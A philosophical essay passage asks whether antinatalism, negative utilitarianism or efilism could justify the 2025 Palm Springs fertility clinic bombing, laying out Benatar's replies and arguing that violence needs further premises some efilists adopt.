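On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four other people, according to The Intercept (2025). The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, a press release about an alleged accomplice, attributes the attack to a "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology", which it summarises as the belief that people should not be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) quotes a recording in which Bartkus allegedly called himself "anti-life" and described IVF as the epitome of the opposite view.

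Bartkus also said that he had mental health problems, so we cannot assume that an argument made him do it. We can ask whether antinatalism would justify such an attack. With the missing steps filled in, the argument would have to be something like this:

1. Coming into existence is always a serious harm.
2. So it is wrong to have children.
3. People may use force to stop others from doing this wrong.
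4. The force may kill or injure people, including bystanders.
5. Bombing a clinic would prevent enough harm to justify it.

Benatar argues only for the first two. In a Philosophical Salon article replying to the press coverage, he rejects the third because he thinks people should have a legal right to do some wrong things. He compares having children to saying things that one has a right to say but ought not to. He also rejects the fourth, writing that death is a serious harm and that killing people violates their right to decide whether their lives are worth continuing. The fifth is a claim about consequences, and the bomb did not even damage the clinic's embryos, which were stored elsewhere.

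Bartkus called himself a *pro-mortalist*, someone in favour of death, and Benatar thinks the press should have paid more attention to that. The asymmetry does not support pro-mortalism, because it compares existing with never having existed. Someone who never exists misses nothing, but a living person who dies loses whatever good was still to come. Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued in 2012 that Benatar's premises nevertheless commit him to thinking death better than continued life. Benatar denies this because he counts death itself as a harm. Even if they were right, it would not follow that anyone may choose death for somebody else.

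Negative utilitarianism can also lead to antinatalism, but it does less to rule out killing. It holds that we should only try to reduce what is bad, and a child who is never born suffers nothing. In the version that counts only suffering, death is not a harm in itself, and a painless end to all life would be the best possible outcome. Benatar is not a utilitarian and does not rely on this view. So two people can agree that having children is wrong but disagree completely about killing, because they start from different premises.

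Online followers of *efilism* ("life" spelled backwards), which opposes all life, are divided over violence. GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremism online, reports that several prominent efilists have excused or encouraged violence, while others do not regard themselves as violent. It sees the choice of a clinic as a target as a sign of deep commitment to efilist ideas. Benatar is right that antinatalism does not entail violence, and that violence by some Christians and vegans has not discredited Christianity or veganism. But efilism, as some of its leaders present it, already includes the kind of further premises needed to justify violence.

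Chappell's second safeguard would have ruled out the bombing without anyone having to refute Benatar. It is less clear how his distinction between arguments would classify antinatalism, which widens concern to children who do not yet exist but which some people also use to excuse harming those who do. It seems better to apply the distinction to actions. Someone whom Benatar convinces can decide not to have children, try to persuade others, and change their mind later if they find a mistake in the table, whereas a death at the clinic would have been irreversible.
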